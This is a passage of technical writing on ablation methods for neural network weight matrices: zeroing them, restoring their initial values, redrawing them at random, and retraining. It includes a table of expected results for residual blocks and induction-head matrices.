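Setting a matrix to zero can hide the model's dependence on it if another part performs the same function. For example, if two attention heads copy the same token, deleting one may do no harm even though deleting both breaks the circuit. Zeroing a matrix can also exaggerate the dependence, because later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

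A network can still be using a matrix even if restoring the matrix's initial values does not hurt performance, as with the upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' MNIST network. A frozen matrix always passes this test because it still has its initial values, so restoring them changes nothing.

Training may have made the weights larger or smaller, so redrawing them at random from the initialization rule can change their scale as well as their individual values. Heap and colleagues avoided this by giving the random weights the same variance as the trained ones. Several redraws are better than one, since a single draw can be unusually good or bad.

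Retraining around a new draw tests what the architecture can do, which may differ from what the original network did. The expected results for three kinds of matrix show the problem:

| Matrix | Zero | Restore | Redraw | Redraw and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable residual block | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Frozen random matrix $R$ in an induction head | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
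| Trained key matrix in the same head | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works if $R$ can be trained |

The trained key matrix contains learned information, but a network can also work with a random one if its other matrices learn to fit it. The last column therefore cannot distinguish the three cases or show whether the new random matrix is useful. Testing whether it is useful requires another run with the matrix removed and the rest retrained, as with Zhang and colleagues' frozen blocks.
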